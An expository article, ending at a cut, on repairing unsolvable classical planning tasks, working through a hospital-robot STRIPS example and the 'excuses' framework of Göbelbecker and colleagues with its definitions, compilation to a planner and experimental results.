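# Repairing an unsolvable planning task: changing the initial state or the domain model so that a plan exists

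## Planning tasks, and the places where an unsolvable one can be changed

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a person describes the present situation, the available actions and the goal in a formal language, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. If no such sequence exists, the planner can at best report that the task is unsolvable, and whoever wrote the description has to find out what to change. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, rank such repairs among the hardest kinds of model editing for people, because there is no faulty plan to learn from.

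An unsolvable planning task can be changed in three places, which *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) lists as the goal, the initial state and the set of actions. These changes are easiest to understand in STRIPS, the simplest planning formalism, which is named after an early planning program.

### States, actions and plans

A fact is a statement about the world that is true or false in a given state, such as "the door is locked". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which are the facts it needs, and two lists of effects: add(*a*), the facts it makes true, and del(*a*), the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in state *s* only if all its preconditions are in *s*. Applying it gives the next state:

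*s′* = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words: take out the deleted facts, then put in the added ones, and leave everything else alone. (A fact on both lists therefore ends up true.)

The facts and actions form the domain model, which many tasks can share. A planning task consists of a domain model, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact. Each action must be applicable in the state produced by the actions before it. If the goal already holds in the initial state, the empty sequence is a plan. A task is unsolvable if no plan exists, which a planner running out of time does not prove.

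In practice, people write action schemas with variables, such as drive(?truck, ?from, ?to), usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Grounding replaces the variables with every suitable combination of objects, so one schema yields many ordinary actions, and an edit to the schema changes all of them.

### A robot outside a ward

In this example, a hospital robot stands in a hall and has to get into a ward. The model has three actions and five facts: at-hall, at-ward, clean (the robot is disinfected), gel (the hall has disinfectant gel) and called (the robot has called a nurse).

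| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| disinfect | at-hall, gel | clean | nothing |
| enter | at-hall, clean | at-ward | at-hall |
| call | at-hall | called | nothing |

At the start only at-hall is true. The goal is at-ward.

No plan exists. Only call is applicable in the initial state, and it leads to the state {at-hall, called}. Only call is applicable there too, and it changes nothing. The robot can therefore reach only these two states, and neither contains at-ward. We can see why by working backwards from the goal. Only enter adds at-ward, and enter needs clean. Only disinfect adds clean, and disinfect needs gel, which no action adds.

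A single edit to this task adds or removes one of the five facts in one of eleven lists (the initial state, the goal, and three lists for each of the three actions). Of the 55 possible edits, nine make the task solvable.

| No. | Change | Shortest plan afterwards | What would have to be true in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial state: add gel | disinfect, enter | There is gel in the hall |
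| 2 | Initial state: add clean | enter | The robot is disinfected already |
| 3 | Initial state: add at-ward | empty plan | The robot is in the ward already, and in the hall too |
| 4 | Preconditions: drop gel from disinfect | disinfect, enter | Disinfection works without gel, say with an ultraviolet lamp |
| 5 | Preconditions: drop clean from enter | enter | A robot may go into the ward without disinfection |
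| 6 | Effects: call adds gel | call, disinfect, enter | A nurse answers the call and brings gel |
| 7 | Effects: call adds clean | call, enter | A nurse answers the call and wipes the robot down |
| 8 | Effects: call adds at-ward | call | A call puts the robot in the ward, and leaves it in the hall too |
| 9 | Goal: drop at-ward | empty plan | Nobody needs the robot in the ward |

The broken chain has three missing facts: gel, clean and at-ward. For each fact, an editor can make it true at the start, make it an effect of call (the only action the robot can use), or stop requiring it, which gives the nine changes in the list.

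The nine changes are equal in size, since each switches one fact in one list, but they have little else in common. Change 1 amounts to a delivery of gel. Change 5 lets an undisinfected robot in among patients. Change 3 marks the job as done before it starts and, like change 8, puts the robot in two places at once. Göbelbecker and colleagues prevent this by storing the robot's position in a single variable that holds one value at a time, so setting it to "ward" automatically takes the robot out of the hall. The model here uses separate true-or-false facts, and nothing in it rules out two positions at once.

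Changes 1 to 3 and change 9 affect only this task. Changes 4 to 8 alter the domain model, so they also affect every other task that uses it. For example, after change 5, no errand into the ward requires a clean robot, even on days when the gel dispenser is full.

Some pairs of changes look like the same repair. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2023), in *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, point out that a superfluous precondition can be recast as a missing effect, because having an action supply the fact fixes the problem just as removing the precondition does. Changes 5 and 7 are such a pair, but change 5 removes the requirement, while change 7 keeps it and gives the robot a new way to meet it. If a nurse really does wipe the robot down, change 7 describes the hospital correctly. Otherwise, the model will list the robot as clean when it is not.

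A method that only counts edits cannot detect any of this. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses as a baseline a symbolic repair method that ignores the names of facts and actions and returns an arbitrary repair when several have the same smallest size. Such a method would work the same way if gel, clean and at-ward were renamed p, q and r. It cannot determine whether change 7 corrects the model or makes it false, because that depends on what the nurses do.

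Researchers have mostly limited the possible repairs by ruling out changes to parts of the task. Göbelbecker and colleagues define an excuse as a change to the initial state that alters nothing contributing directly to the goal. This definition allows changes 1 and 2 and excludes 3. They left the actions alone partly because there are far more ways to edit them. Even the hospital task, a toy example, has 5 single edits to the initial state and 45 to the actions. Göbelbecker and colleagues concede that editing the actions may be better when, for instance, the modeller has forgotten an action for unlocking a door.

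Change 9 has little support. Welt, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, give two reasons for protecting the goal: removing it makes any task trivially solvable, and it is the clearest record of what the modeller wanted. Protecting the goal seems right for a robot with one errand. When several goals conflict, giving some up can be sensible. Asked how to make a task solvable, the framework in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) lists the sets of goals that the user could give up.

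### Three reasons why there is no plan

Which of the nine changes is right depends on why the task has no solution. Göbelbecker and colleagues separate "principal reasons" that prohibit a plan from a task description that is incomplete or incorrect. Caglar and colleagues similarly distinguish an author's mistake in specifying the task from a true task that is unsolvable. It helps to split the principal reasons further into shortages and prohibitions, because they call for different responses. A task can then lack a solution for three reasons: the model is wrong, the world lacks something, or a rule forbids every plan.

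A task can be unsolvable because its model is wrong. Welt and colleagues name two typical mistakes, a forgotten effect and a precondition that is too strict. Gragera and colleagues give an example of the first from a bartending domain, in which the action for cleaning a shot glass lacks the effect that the glass becomes clean. Any task that has to reuse the glass is then unsolvable. Marking the glass as clean in the initial state does not help, because it gets dirty again and stays dirty, so only editing the action can fix the problem. The error can also be in the initial state. Göbelbecker and colleagues took up the problem because of a household robot whose sensors often failed. Its vision system would miss an object on a table, and the planner found no plan because the object was missing from its input. In the hospital example, change 1 is the right correction if the dispenser is full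 and a sensor missed it, and change 6 is right if nurses do bring gel when called and the modeller forgot to include that.

In the second case, the model is accurate but the world lacks something the task needs, because the dispenser really is empty. Adding gel to the initial state makes the task solvable on paper, but the plan will fail at its first step unless someone fills the dispenser first. The same edit, Change 1, can therefore mean either that the record was wrong or that someone needs to supply gel.

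Research on environment design deals with accurate models of this kind. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, give the example of a warehouse supervisor who can move shelves that the robot cannot. They add that every edit to the model must correspond to a change that somebody can make in the environment. Change 1 meets this condition if there is gel in the building, and change 8 meets it only if somebody is willing to carry the robot.

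The third reason is a prohibition. An unclean robot could physically roll through the ward door, so if clean is a precondition of enter, that is because someone decided that unclean robots must stay out. The other precondition, at-hall, is a physical requirement, because a robot that is elsewhere cannot go through that door. STRIPS puts both in one list without marking which is physics and which is hospital policy, so a repair method cannot distinguish them from the list alone.

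Rules can also come from outside the actions. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) covers solvable tasks that become unsolvable once the user's own requirements on the plan are added. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats constraints that come from a user's question about a plan, and suggests relaxing them until a solution reappears, then studying what the removed constraints were blocking. This is harmless for explanation, since the user was only asking a question, but as a repair method it would remove the hygiene rule for blocking the plans it was meant to block.

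A task can also be defective because it is solvable. In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) use the goal to describe a condition that should never hold, so any plan exposes a flaw. They then try to make the task unsolvable with as few changes to the actions as possible. If the hospital's designers had written "an unclean robot is in the ward" as such a goal, they would have wanted no plan to exist.

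Some classifications have no category for this third case. *Task planning and explanation with virtual actions* (2022) adds invented actions to a task and uses the kind that appears in the resulting plan to diagnose the failure as either a missing action definition or a conflict between the action models and the world. Under this scheme, a hygiene rule would presumably count as a conflict, as the empty dispenser does.

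The robot is stuck because the dispenser is empty and because the ward admits only clean robots. Removing either obstacle would make a plan possible, so the model alone doesn't identify a single cause. Whether the problem is the missing gel or an overly strict rule depends on which parts of the task are open to change, and someone has to specify those first.

### Repairing a model, repairing a plan, learning a model

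Repairing an unsolvable task is different from plan repair, despite the similar names. Plan repair begins with a task that had a plan. If something unexpected happens during execution, such as a wall appearing where the map showed a corridor, the agent adjusts the rest of its plan, ideally keeping most of what people have already checked. The goal and the actions stay the same. An unsolvable task has no plan to adjust, and replanning cannot produce one.

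Model learning, or model acquisition, creates the description, often from recorded action sequences. Bercher and colleagues distinguish it from repair using a four-level scale from earlier work. An initial model is not yet syntactically correct. A compilable model is syntactically correct and a planner can parse it, but it does not capture the full dynamics of the domain. A runnable model lets a planner solve at least some of the intended problems. A proven model meets the requirements of its application. They define acquisition as refining an initial or compilable model according to available domain knowledge, and they count an empty model as initial. Repair takes a model at any level, together with a set of constraints, and refines the model to satisfy them. On this scale the hospital model is runnable, since a planner finds a plan as soon as there is gel, and fixing it is repair.

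The boundary between model repair and model learning is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The survey treats learning as a special case of repair, because repair may also start from an almost empty model. In practice, though, the two tend to use different inputs. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair* that existing repair methods use either a complete plan or no plan at all, whereas learning methods often draw on a range of observations.

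For Bercher and colleagues, a domain model consists of facts and actions only, so excuses, which change the initial state, do not quite meet their criterion for inclusion. They cover excuses anyway because of their importance. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) uses the narrower term "domain repair" for work that edits the actions and leaves the initial state and the goal alone. The unit of domain repair is the atomic repair, which adds or removes one fact in the preconditions or effects of one action. Changes 4 to 8 are atomic repairs.

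For an unsolvable task, the constraint in the survey's definition is only that at least one plan exists. Removing every precondition of every action in the hospital example would satisfy it, but Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot remark that nobody would agree to such a repair. They therefore look for the fewest edits, as most others do, which rules out deleting every precondition. Changes 4 to 8 still tie at one edit each, so this criterion ranks the ultraviolet lamp and the unwashed robot equally.

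## Excuses: changing the initial state

In the hospital example, change 1 adds gel to the initial state and change 2 adds clean. The two changes are equal in size, but Göbelbecker and colleagues rank them by cause. With gel in the hall, the robot could clean itself, but being clean would not get it any gel, so it is better to report the missing gel.

Göbelbecker and colleagues open with the example of a household robot that is in the living room when it is told to tidy the kitchen table. The kitchen door is locked, so the planner finds no plan. Instead of only reporting this failure, the robot would be more useful if it could add that it would manage the job if the door were unlocked. Göbelbecker and colleagues call such a statement an excuse. It is a counterfactual claim that the planner would find a plan if the task were changed slightly. A modeller can use an excuse to find a mistake in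 the task description. A robot at work can use it as a starting point, for instance by asking a person to unlock the door.

The real robot, with its unreliable sensors, came from the DESIRE project. Its developers could not foresee everything that might go wrong in a home. Since their planner accepted any task written in its input language, they wanted an equally general diagnosis, with no special code for tables or doors.

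They left the goal alone because choosing which goals to drop was already a separate research problem, over-subscription planning, and because ignoring a goal hardly explains why the robot cannot reach it. They left the actions alone because there were so many possible edits, and because a change to the initial state seemed to them the most intuitive kind of explanation. Leaving the actions alone rules out some repairs. Nebel and Göbelbecker (2015) point out in *Try to find a good excuse!*, the slides of a workshop talk, that every change to the initial state has a counterpart among changes to the actions, but not the other way round. In the hospital, adding gel at the start has the same result as dropping gel from the preconditions of disinfect. If the modeller had forgotten the action enter, however, the only change to the initial state that could replace it would be to put the robot in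 the ward.

### What counts as an excuse

The workshop slides define excuses for plain STRIPS in a way that fits the hospital example. For an initial state *I*, a goal *G* and a set of facts *E*, let *I*[*E*] be the initial state with the truth value of every fact in *E* flipped. The set *E* is an excuse if the original task is unsolvable, the task that starts from *I*[*E*] is solvable, and *E* contains no fact mentioned in *G*.

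The hospital model has five facts, and at-ward is the goal, so an excuse may switch any of the other four. That gives 16 possible sets of facts to switch. The eight sets that include at-hall leave the robot without a location, so no action is applicable. Of the other eight, six contain gel or clean. These six are the excuses, and they do not include Change 3.

The 2010 definition covers richer tasks. The initial state assigns values to variables, such as the robot's position, and a variable may also have no known value. The goal can be any logical formula. A variable *f* contributes to the goal if, in some state where the goal is false, giving *f* some other value makes the goal true. An excuse may not change any variable that contributes to the goal. It may add objects, because a robot that has not yet seen the whole room may not know about all of them, but it may not delete any. Göbelbecker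 and colleagues argue that a change to an object's properties can nearly always replace a deletion.

If the goal is for the robot to be somewhere, this ban prevents an excuse from changing the robot's position at all, because the position contributes to the goal. The ban is meant to rule out starting the robot in the ward, but it also rules out starting it in a side room with another way into the ward. If a robot has misjudged where it is, that error could therefore never be given as an excuse. In the STRIPS version, the ban covers only at-ward. Nebel and Göbelbecker mention a more restrictive option, which bars changes to every fact that cannot hold together with a goal fact and would therefore cover at-hall as well.

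Using variables also affects how changes are counted. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) propose a similar idea without citing the 2010 paper. They use true-or-false facts and measure the distance between two initial states by the number of facts that differ. In their example, a delivery driver is at a coffee shop, the truck is at the depot, and the driver cannot walk from one to the other. They suggest starting the driver at the depot instead, which takes one edit to remove the driver from the coffee shop and another to add the driver at the depot. Making only the second edit would also make the task solvable, but it would put the driver in two places at once.

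To keep such cases out, Gigante and colleagues let the user write plausibility constraints, formulas that the changed task must satisfy. One constraint could forbid the truck from being in two places, and another could reproduce the ban on goal facts by requiring that the robot not start in the ward. But their definition has no counterpart to the causal ranking, so in the hospital example, gel and clean would tie at one edit each.

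### Acceptable, good and perfect excuses

An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of it would have been enough. Formally, *E* is at least as acceptable as *E′* if *E* ⊆ *E′* (and, where excuses add objects, if the objects of *E* are also among those of *E′*), and an acceptable excuse is a minimal one in this order. Of the six excuses in the hospital example, only {gel} and {clean} are acceptable. The set {gel, clean} is not, because gel alone suffices, and neither is any set containing called, because the call is never needed. The order ignores size, so an excuse with five changes can be acceptable alongside an excuse with one, provided that it needs all five.

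Logicians have long studied similar problems. Abduction is the search for a minimal set of assumptions that, together with a theory, implies an observation, and consistency-based diagnosis is the search for a minimal set of parts to treat as faulty. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge these parallels but note that a planning task also contains actions that turn one state into another. One excuse can therefore bring about another, which is the basis of their next distinction.

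Suppose that *E* is an acceptable excuse and that Ψ is a plan that works once *E* is applied. Let nec(*I*[*E*], Ψ, *G*) be everything that must be true at the start for Ψ to run and reach the goal. Another acceptable excuse *E′* is at least as good as *E* if it is also an acceptable excuse for a task with the same original initial state and actions but with nec(*I*[*E*], Ψ, *G*) as its goal. In other words, the robot could start from the state *E′* produces and reach one in which Ψ works. (The printed formula computes nec from the state changed by *E′*, which looks like a mistake because Ψ is a plan for *E*.)

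In the hospital example, the first excuse is {clean}. The plan is enter, which needs at-hall and clean, so these two facts become the new goal. The original initial state contains only at-hall, and the new task is unsolvable because there is no gel. Adding gel solves it, since the robot can then disinfect itself while still in the hall. Adding clean is no longer allowed because it is now part of the goal. So {gel} is at least as good an excuse as {clean}.

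In the other direction, the plan with {gel} is disinfect followed by enter, which needs at-hall and gel. Adding clean does not produce gel. Only adding gel itself would, and gel is now a goal fact. So {clean} (change 2) is not at least as good as {gel} (change 1), and {gel} is strictly better. No excuse is better than {gel}, so it is a good excuse.

The slides give a simpler definition of the same preference, in which *E* is preferable to *E′* if some plan from *I*[*E*] to the goal passes through a state that satisfies *E′*. For example, adding gel is preferable to making the robot clean, because with gel the robot becomes clean partway through its plan. Nebel and Göbelbecker warn that this relation is not transitive. Excuse A may lead to B, and B to C, but the actions that lead from A to B may use up something the robot needs for C. They suggest taking the transitive closure, which adds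 the link from A to C.

Several good excuses often remain, and costs can decide among them. Each variable has a cost, the cost of an excuse is the sum of the costs of its changes, and the good excuses with the lowest cost are called perfect. The only requirement is that adding changes to an excuse must not lower its cost. These costs are estimates, because the planner has no action that turns the real initial state into the one in the excuse. Nebel and Göbelbecker list other ways of choosing, such as taking the fewest facts or sorting facts into priority classes.

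An excuse that is not good cannot be perfect, however low its cost. Suppose a nurse could wipe the robot down in a minute, but the gel is out of stock for a week. Even if a user set the cost of clean to 1 and the cost of gel to 10, {gel} would still be the perfect excuse, because {clean} is eliminated before costs are compared. The ranking identifies the deepest missing fact in the model, which may not be the easiest one for a person to supply.

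### Keys behind each other's doors

Göbelbecker and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a robot in a three-room building. The robot is in room 0, which has a locked door to each of the other rooms: door 1 leads to room 1, and door 2 leads to room 2. Key 1, which opens door 1, is in room 2, and key 2, which opens door 2, is in room 1. The robot has to reach room 1, but no plan exists because each key is behind the door that the other key opens.

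| Excuse | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| Door 1 is unlocked | Enters room 1 |
| The robot holds key 1, or key 1 lies in room 0 | Unlocks door 1 and enters |
| Door 2 is unlocked | Fetches key 1 from room 2, unlocks door 1 and enters |
| The robot holds key 2, or key 2 lies in room 0 | Unlocks door 2, fetches key 1, unlocks door 1 and enters |
| There is an additional key to door 1, in the robot's hand | Unlocks door 1 and enters |

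Moving both keys to room 0 would also work, but that excuse is not acceptable, since moving either one is enough.

Göbelbecker and colleagues find the unlocked door 1 unsatisfactory as an excuse, because the robot could unlock that door itself if key 1 lay in room 0 or if door 2 were unlocked. An unlocked door 2 has a deeper explanation too, since a robot holding key 2 could unlock it. But if door 2 were unlocked, the robot could get key 2 by fetching key 1 from room 2, opening door 1 and picking up key 2 in room 1. Each of these two excuses therefore explains the other, and the search for a deeper excuse is circular, as in the children's song *There's a Hole in the Bucket*, where mending the bucket requires a bucket.

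If a good excuse had to be one that no other excuse explains, an additional key would qualify, because no action in the model produces keys, but no excuse on the circle would. Göbelbecker and colleagues thought that people would find an unlocked door at least as natural an excuse as a key that does not exist. They therefore count an excuse as good if no other excuse is better, or if it and a different excuse are each at least as good as the other.

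This weakens the objection to unlocking door 1. With door 1 open, the robot could walk into room 1, take key 2 and open door 2, so the open door 1 also seems to belong to the circle. In a similar example in the slides, Nebel and Göbelbecker list both doors and both keys, and conclude that all excuses in a circle are equally plausible and should count as equivalent. The causal ranking then can't separate them, so which lock or key the robot should mention depends only on the costs.

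### Searching for excuses with an ordinary planner

Göbelbecker and colleagues compiled the search for an excuse into an ordinary planning task and ran an existing planner on it. This is possible because deciding whether an excuse exists is about as hard as planning, as long as the number of new objects is limited. The compiled task contains extra actions, called change operators, that edit the initial state. A plan for it begins with a few edits and continues with actions for the robot.

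All edits must come before the first ordinary action. Otherwise, the planner could move a key in the middle of the plan whenever the robot got stuck. The compilation enforces this order with a fact called `started`, which is initially false. Every ordinary action makes it true, and every change operator requires it to be false, so no edits are possible once the robot has acted.

Planners usually work with a fixed list of objects, so the compilation allows for new objects by adding a few spares to the list, such as two extra keys, and marking each as unused. An additional operator can remove the mark, again only before `started` is true, and other change operators can then give the object its properties. Ordinary actions cannot use an object that is still marked as unused. In theory a task might need an unreasonable number of spares, so in practice the program allows only a small fixed number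 of each type.

The last step is to set the costs. A planner that minimised the total cost of edits and actions might add an edit to shorten the robot's route. To prevent this, the compilation multiplies the cost of every edit by a number α that is at least as large as an upper bound on the length of a plan for the original task. Avoiding an edit then always reduces the total cost more than saving steps does.

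The compiled hospital task looks like this, with α = 10 and a cost of 1 for each ordinary action:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| set-gel | gel false, started false | gel | 10 |
| set-clean | clean false, started false | clean | 10 |
| disinfect | at-hall, gel | clean, started | 1 |
| enter | at-hall, clean | at-ward, started (and deletes at-hall) | 1 |
| call | at-hall | called, started | 1 |

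The plan (set-gel, disinfect, enter) costs 12. The plan (set-clean, enter) costs 11, because the robot skips the disinfect step. An optimal planner therefore returns {clean}, the excuse that the definitions rank lower.

The program corrects this by regression, which means repeating the search with a new goal. If an excuse includes a change the robot might bring about itself, the program takes what the plan requires as the new goal and looks for an excuse again. Here the new goal is at-hall and clean, so set-gel is the only usable edit and the new excuse is {gel}. Another round, with gel as part of the goal, finds nothing. When that happens, the program returns the last excuse it found. On a circle, the rounds eventually produce only excuses the program has already seen, and it then returns the lowest-cost one on the circle.

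### Which facts the planner may change

A change operator for every fact would make the compiled task enormous, so Göbelbecker and colleagues keep only the changes that could form part of a good excuse. The program first works backwards from the goal to collect the values that might matter. For the goal at-ward, it collects clean and then gel but never reaches called, so there is no operator set-called.

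It selects the static changes among these. A change from one value to another is static if no sequence of actions could make it, even ignoring everything else those actions need. Adding gel is static because no action changes it. The definition also includes some changes to variables that actions can change. A truck can drive from any place to any other, but if its location is missing from the record, no drive action applies to it, so giving it a location is a static change. Restricting excuses to static changes does not ensure that they are safe. A valid inspection certificate may well be a static fact, and an excuse can assert that one exists.

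The program also adds variables that depend on each other in a cycle, which is how set-clean got into the hospital task. The robot has to be in the hall to disinfect itself and has to be clean to leave the hall, so its position and cleanliness depend on each other. The program doesn't add position because of the ban on goal facts.

Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that good excuses change only static variables if three conditions hold. The dependencies between variables must contain no cycle. Every variable that actions can change must be strongly connected, which means that actions can in principle lead from any value that matters for the goal to any other. Every static variable must be mutex-free, which means that changing it to make one step possible does not make another step impossible.

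The proof starts from an excuse containing a change that the robot could in principle make itself through some sequence of actions. One can replace this change with the static facts that those actions need. The robot then carries out the actions and restores whatever it disturbed on the way. This gives a deeper excuse with only static changes.

The robot needs strong connections to restore things. Suppose the hospital kept its gel in a cellar, and the robot could go down but not come back up. The robot could then use the gel to become clean in the cellar, but it couldn't return to the hall to enter the ward, so the gel would not explain the cleanliness. Mutex-freeness prevents a different problem, in which an excuse changes key 2 to open door 1 and leaves no key for door 2. Adding a new key for door 1 avoids the conflict, and this is always possible for the unlock action because it accepts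 any key that fits the door.

A second theorem allows cycles if each contains at least one mutex-free variable. Good excuses may then also change variables on a cycle. The hospital model still doesn't meet the conditions, because the robot has no action for leaving the ward, so its position is not strongly connected. The method finds the right excuse there anyway. Göbelbecker and colleagues concede that many standard domains do not satisfy the conditions as a whole, but say that enough variables usually do for the restriction to save a lot of time at little loss. Nebel and Göbelbecker are more cautious in the slides, warning that the method may miss some excuses on general domains.

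Two further theorems assume that the planner is optimal. First, an optimal plan for the compiled task always yields an acceptable excuse. If a smaller set of the same changes had been enough, a plan using that set would have had a lower total cost, even if the robot needed more steps. Second, if the excuse changes only static facts, it is perfect.

For excuses that need regression there is no such guarantee, and the final excuse may cost more than necessary. For example, the hospital ward might also have a permanently locked side door that the robot could use without being clean. If clean costs 1, the side door 3 and gel 10, the planner first returns {clean}, the cheapest edit. Regression then looks for a way for the robot to become clean in the hall. Unlocking the side door does not help with that, so the program ends with {gel} at a cost of 10. That edit would have been a good excuse for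 the original task at a cost of 3, but the search dropped it in the first round when it chose {clean}.

### Experiments on damaged tasks

For their main experiment, Göbelbecker and colleagues took solvable tasks from three domains used in past planning competitions: Logistics (parcels, trucks and aeroplanes), Rovers and Storage. They deleted random facts from the initial state or removed objects that every plan needed. In Logistics, for instance, they deleted the record of which city a place belongs to, all the trucks in one city, or all the aeroplanes. They put each task through four successive rounds of deletion, which gave them the intact version and four increasingly incomplete ones.

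They ran the planning system Fast Downward with a satisficing search, which accepts a plan without proof that it has the lowest cost, and with an optimal search, which continues until it has that proof. Both searches had limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. Filling in a missing value cost 0.5 and replacing an existing value cost 1, because the two initial states are compared entry by entry and a replacement removes one entry and adds another.

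The table shows selected results, with the cost of the excuse in brackets. The intact tasks need no excuse, but they already include the change operators.

| Task | Intact, satisficing | Intact, optimal | Four rounds of deletions, satisficing | Four rounds of deletions, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics-04 | 0.78 s | 1.43 s | 0.52 s (2.5) | 1.29 s (2.5) |
| logistics-08 | 1.27 s | 76.80 s | 0.96 s (5.5) | 1,759.87 s (4.5) |
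| logistics-14 | 4.73 s | none in time | 2.71 s (6.0) | none in time |
| rovers-04 | 5.01 s | 6.53 s | 9.45 s (12.0) | none in time |
| storage-01 | 1.77 s | 1.83 s | 1.82 s (4.5) | 11.12 s (3.5) |
| storage-10 | 88.07 s | 214.10 s | 257.10 s (4.0) | none in time |
| storage-15 | 1,383.65 s | none in time | none in time | none in time |

The trade-off between speed and cost is clearest on logistics-08 after four rounds of deletions, where the satisficing search found an excuse in under a second and the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost lower by one point. Over all 68 damaged tasks, the satisficing search found an excuse for 60 and the optimal search for 29. The satisficing search matched the optimal cost on 21 of those 29. The largest difference in cost was on rovers-04 after two rounds, where the satisficing search returned an excuse of cost 5 and the optimal search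 returned one of cost 2. The satisficing search was also slower on that task, taking 69 seconds against 22.

Further deletions barely affected the satisficing search but often slowed the optimal search badly. Göbelbecker and colleagues suggest that a task with more missing facts has many more acceptable excuses, so it is easy to find one but hard to prove that it is optimal.

The minimum cost of an excuse does not always rise with the number of deletions. For logistics-04, the minimum-cost excuse cost 1.5 after two rounds of deletions and 1.0 after three. This is probably because replacing a value costs 1, but the same correction costs only 0.5 once a round of deletions has removed that value.

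Storage was slow even when nothing was missing, with the intact version of storage-15 taking 23 minutes. The change operators cause this by making static facts, which are the best candidates for an excuse, changeable. Storage has a static predicate, connected, that records which areas are next to each other. A planner normally uses such facts to shrink the task before the search begins. In a depot with 20 areas in a row, it keeps only the 38 moves between neighbours and drops the connections from the state because they never vary. Once a change operator can connect any two areas, the planner has to keep all 380 possible moves, and every state has to record which areas are connected.

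Göbelbecker and colleagues knew what they had deleted, but they report only times and costs. They do not compare the excuses with the deletions, so the experiment does not show how often an excuse named the missing fact. For a robot with a faulty camera, that rate would matter more than the times or costs.

Damage of this kind is unlikely to create circular excuses, so they built a second set of tasks for those. The rooms form a ring, numbered from 0 to *n*. A locked one-way door leads from each room to the next, and an unlocked door leads from room *n* back to room 0. The key to each locked door is in the room the door leads from, except the key to door 0, which is in room *n*. A good excuse is always that door 0 is unlocked or that the robot holds its key, but the program needs more rounds of regression to find it as the ring grows.

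| Rooms | Satisficing search | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 s (1) | 0.97 s (1) |
| 6 | 2.19 s (2) | 10.69 s (1) |
| 9 | 14.22 s (2) | 158.28 s (1) |
| 12 | 72.65 s (2) | 1,175.23 s (1) |
| 16 | 821.82 s (2) | none in time |

As the ring grew from 4 to 11 rooms, each additional room multiplied the time of the optimal search by about 2.3 to 2.5, and from 13 rooms on the search found nothing within the limit. The satisficing search reached 16 rooms, but from 6 rooms on its excuses had twice the minimum cost. Göbelbecker and colleagues conclude that planning time scales well with the size of the ring, which seems generous, although the times are adequate for a robot in a flat with a handful of locked doors.

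### Acting on an excuse

*Why Couldn't You do that?* objects that excuses give no intuitive explanation of why a task is unsolvable and only identify values whose change would make it solvable. This is partly fair. The excuse "if there were gel in the hall" does not tell a nurse that the ward admits only clean robots, which is half of the reason the task is unsolvable. But the nurse can still act on the excuse by checking the dispenser.

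As with change 1, an excuse can point to a wrong record or to a real shortage. A later robot, Dora, found out which by asking. *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, by Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, describes how Dora's plans may begin with assumptions. These resemble the change operators in that they must come before any physical action, and a fixed supply of virtual objects stands in for things the robot has not seen yet. But each assumption has a probability instead of a penalty. When looking for a magazine in an unfamiliar building, Dora assumes that an unexplored opening leads to a meeting room (probability 0.3) and that the meeting room contains a magazine (0.8). The plan therefore has about a 24 percent chance of working, which the planner weighs against the effort of the trip. Dora then goes and looks, and discovers during execution if an assumption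 is false.

If the search fails everywhere, Dora looks for further assumptions that would have led to exactly what it observed. In the magazine example, it assumes that the meeting room contains a container and that the magazine is inside it. Hanheide and colleagues had to rule out a trivial solution here too, in which the planner explains the failure by withdrawing the assumption that the magazine was in the room, without placing it anywhere else. They therefore require an explanation to assign a definite value to every unknown that the failed actions depended on. Dora then plans to find a person and asks whether there is a container in the room and whether the magazine is in it. It updates its map only if the answer is yes.

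Static facts are also useful when a task is already solvable. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, describe work on planning opportunities, which involves computing in advance which static facts would permit a better plan if they changed, then monitoring those facts during execution. For example, a truck might monitor for a new road. They also write that all this work on initial states, including the 2010 paper, considers only facts already true in the initial state, and they propose object creation as a way to go further. That description is hard to reconcile with the 2010 method, which makes false facts true and has a supply of spare keys.

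An excuse can also help when the problem lies in the actions rather than the initial state. In *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning* (2023), a robot has to put a plate in a drawer but does not know how to open drawers. The excuse is that the drawer is open. A person then demonstrates only how to reach that state, and the robot plans the rest. In experiments and a pilot user study, this cut demonstration time by 61 percent compared with demonstrating the whole task. The excuse identified the missing skill, but the lasting repair was teaching the robot that skill. Nebel and Göbelbecker ended their slides by asking whether there are reasonable definitions of excuses that change the actions.

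## Repairing the actions when no correct plan is known

It is hard to say which changes to the actions are reasonable, because unreasonable changes can make any task with at least one action solvable. Suppose an unsolvable task has initial state *I*, goal *G* and an action *a*. If we delete all the preconditions of *a* and add every goal fact to its effects, *a* is applicable in *I* and makes every goal fact true. This holds even if *a* also deletes some goal facts, because additions are applied after deletions. So *a* alone is a plan, and the change takes at most |pre(*a*)| + |*G*| atomic repairs.

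The hospital task can be made solvable with one edit. The action call has only the precondition at-hall, which is true at the start, so no precondition has to be removed. The goal is the single fact at-ward, so it is enough to add at-ward to the effects of call. This is change 8, and it means that the robot gets to the ward by phoning a nurse, without travelling there. Asking for the fewest edits doesn't rule out this repair, since no repair can have fewer than one.

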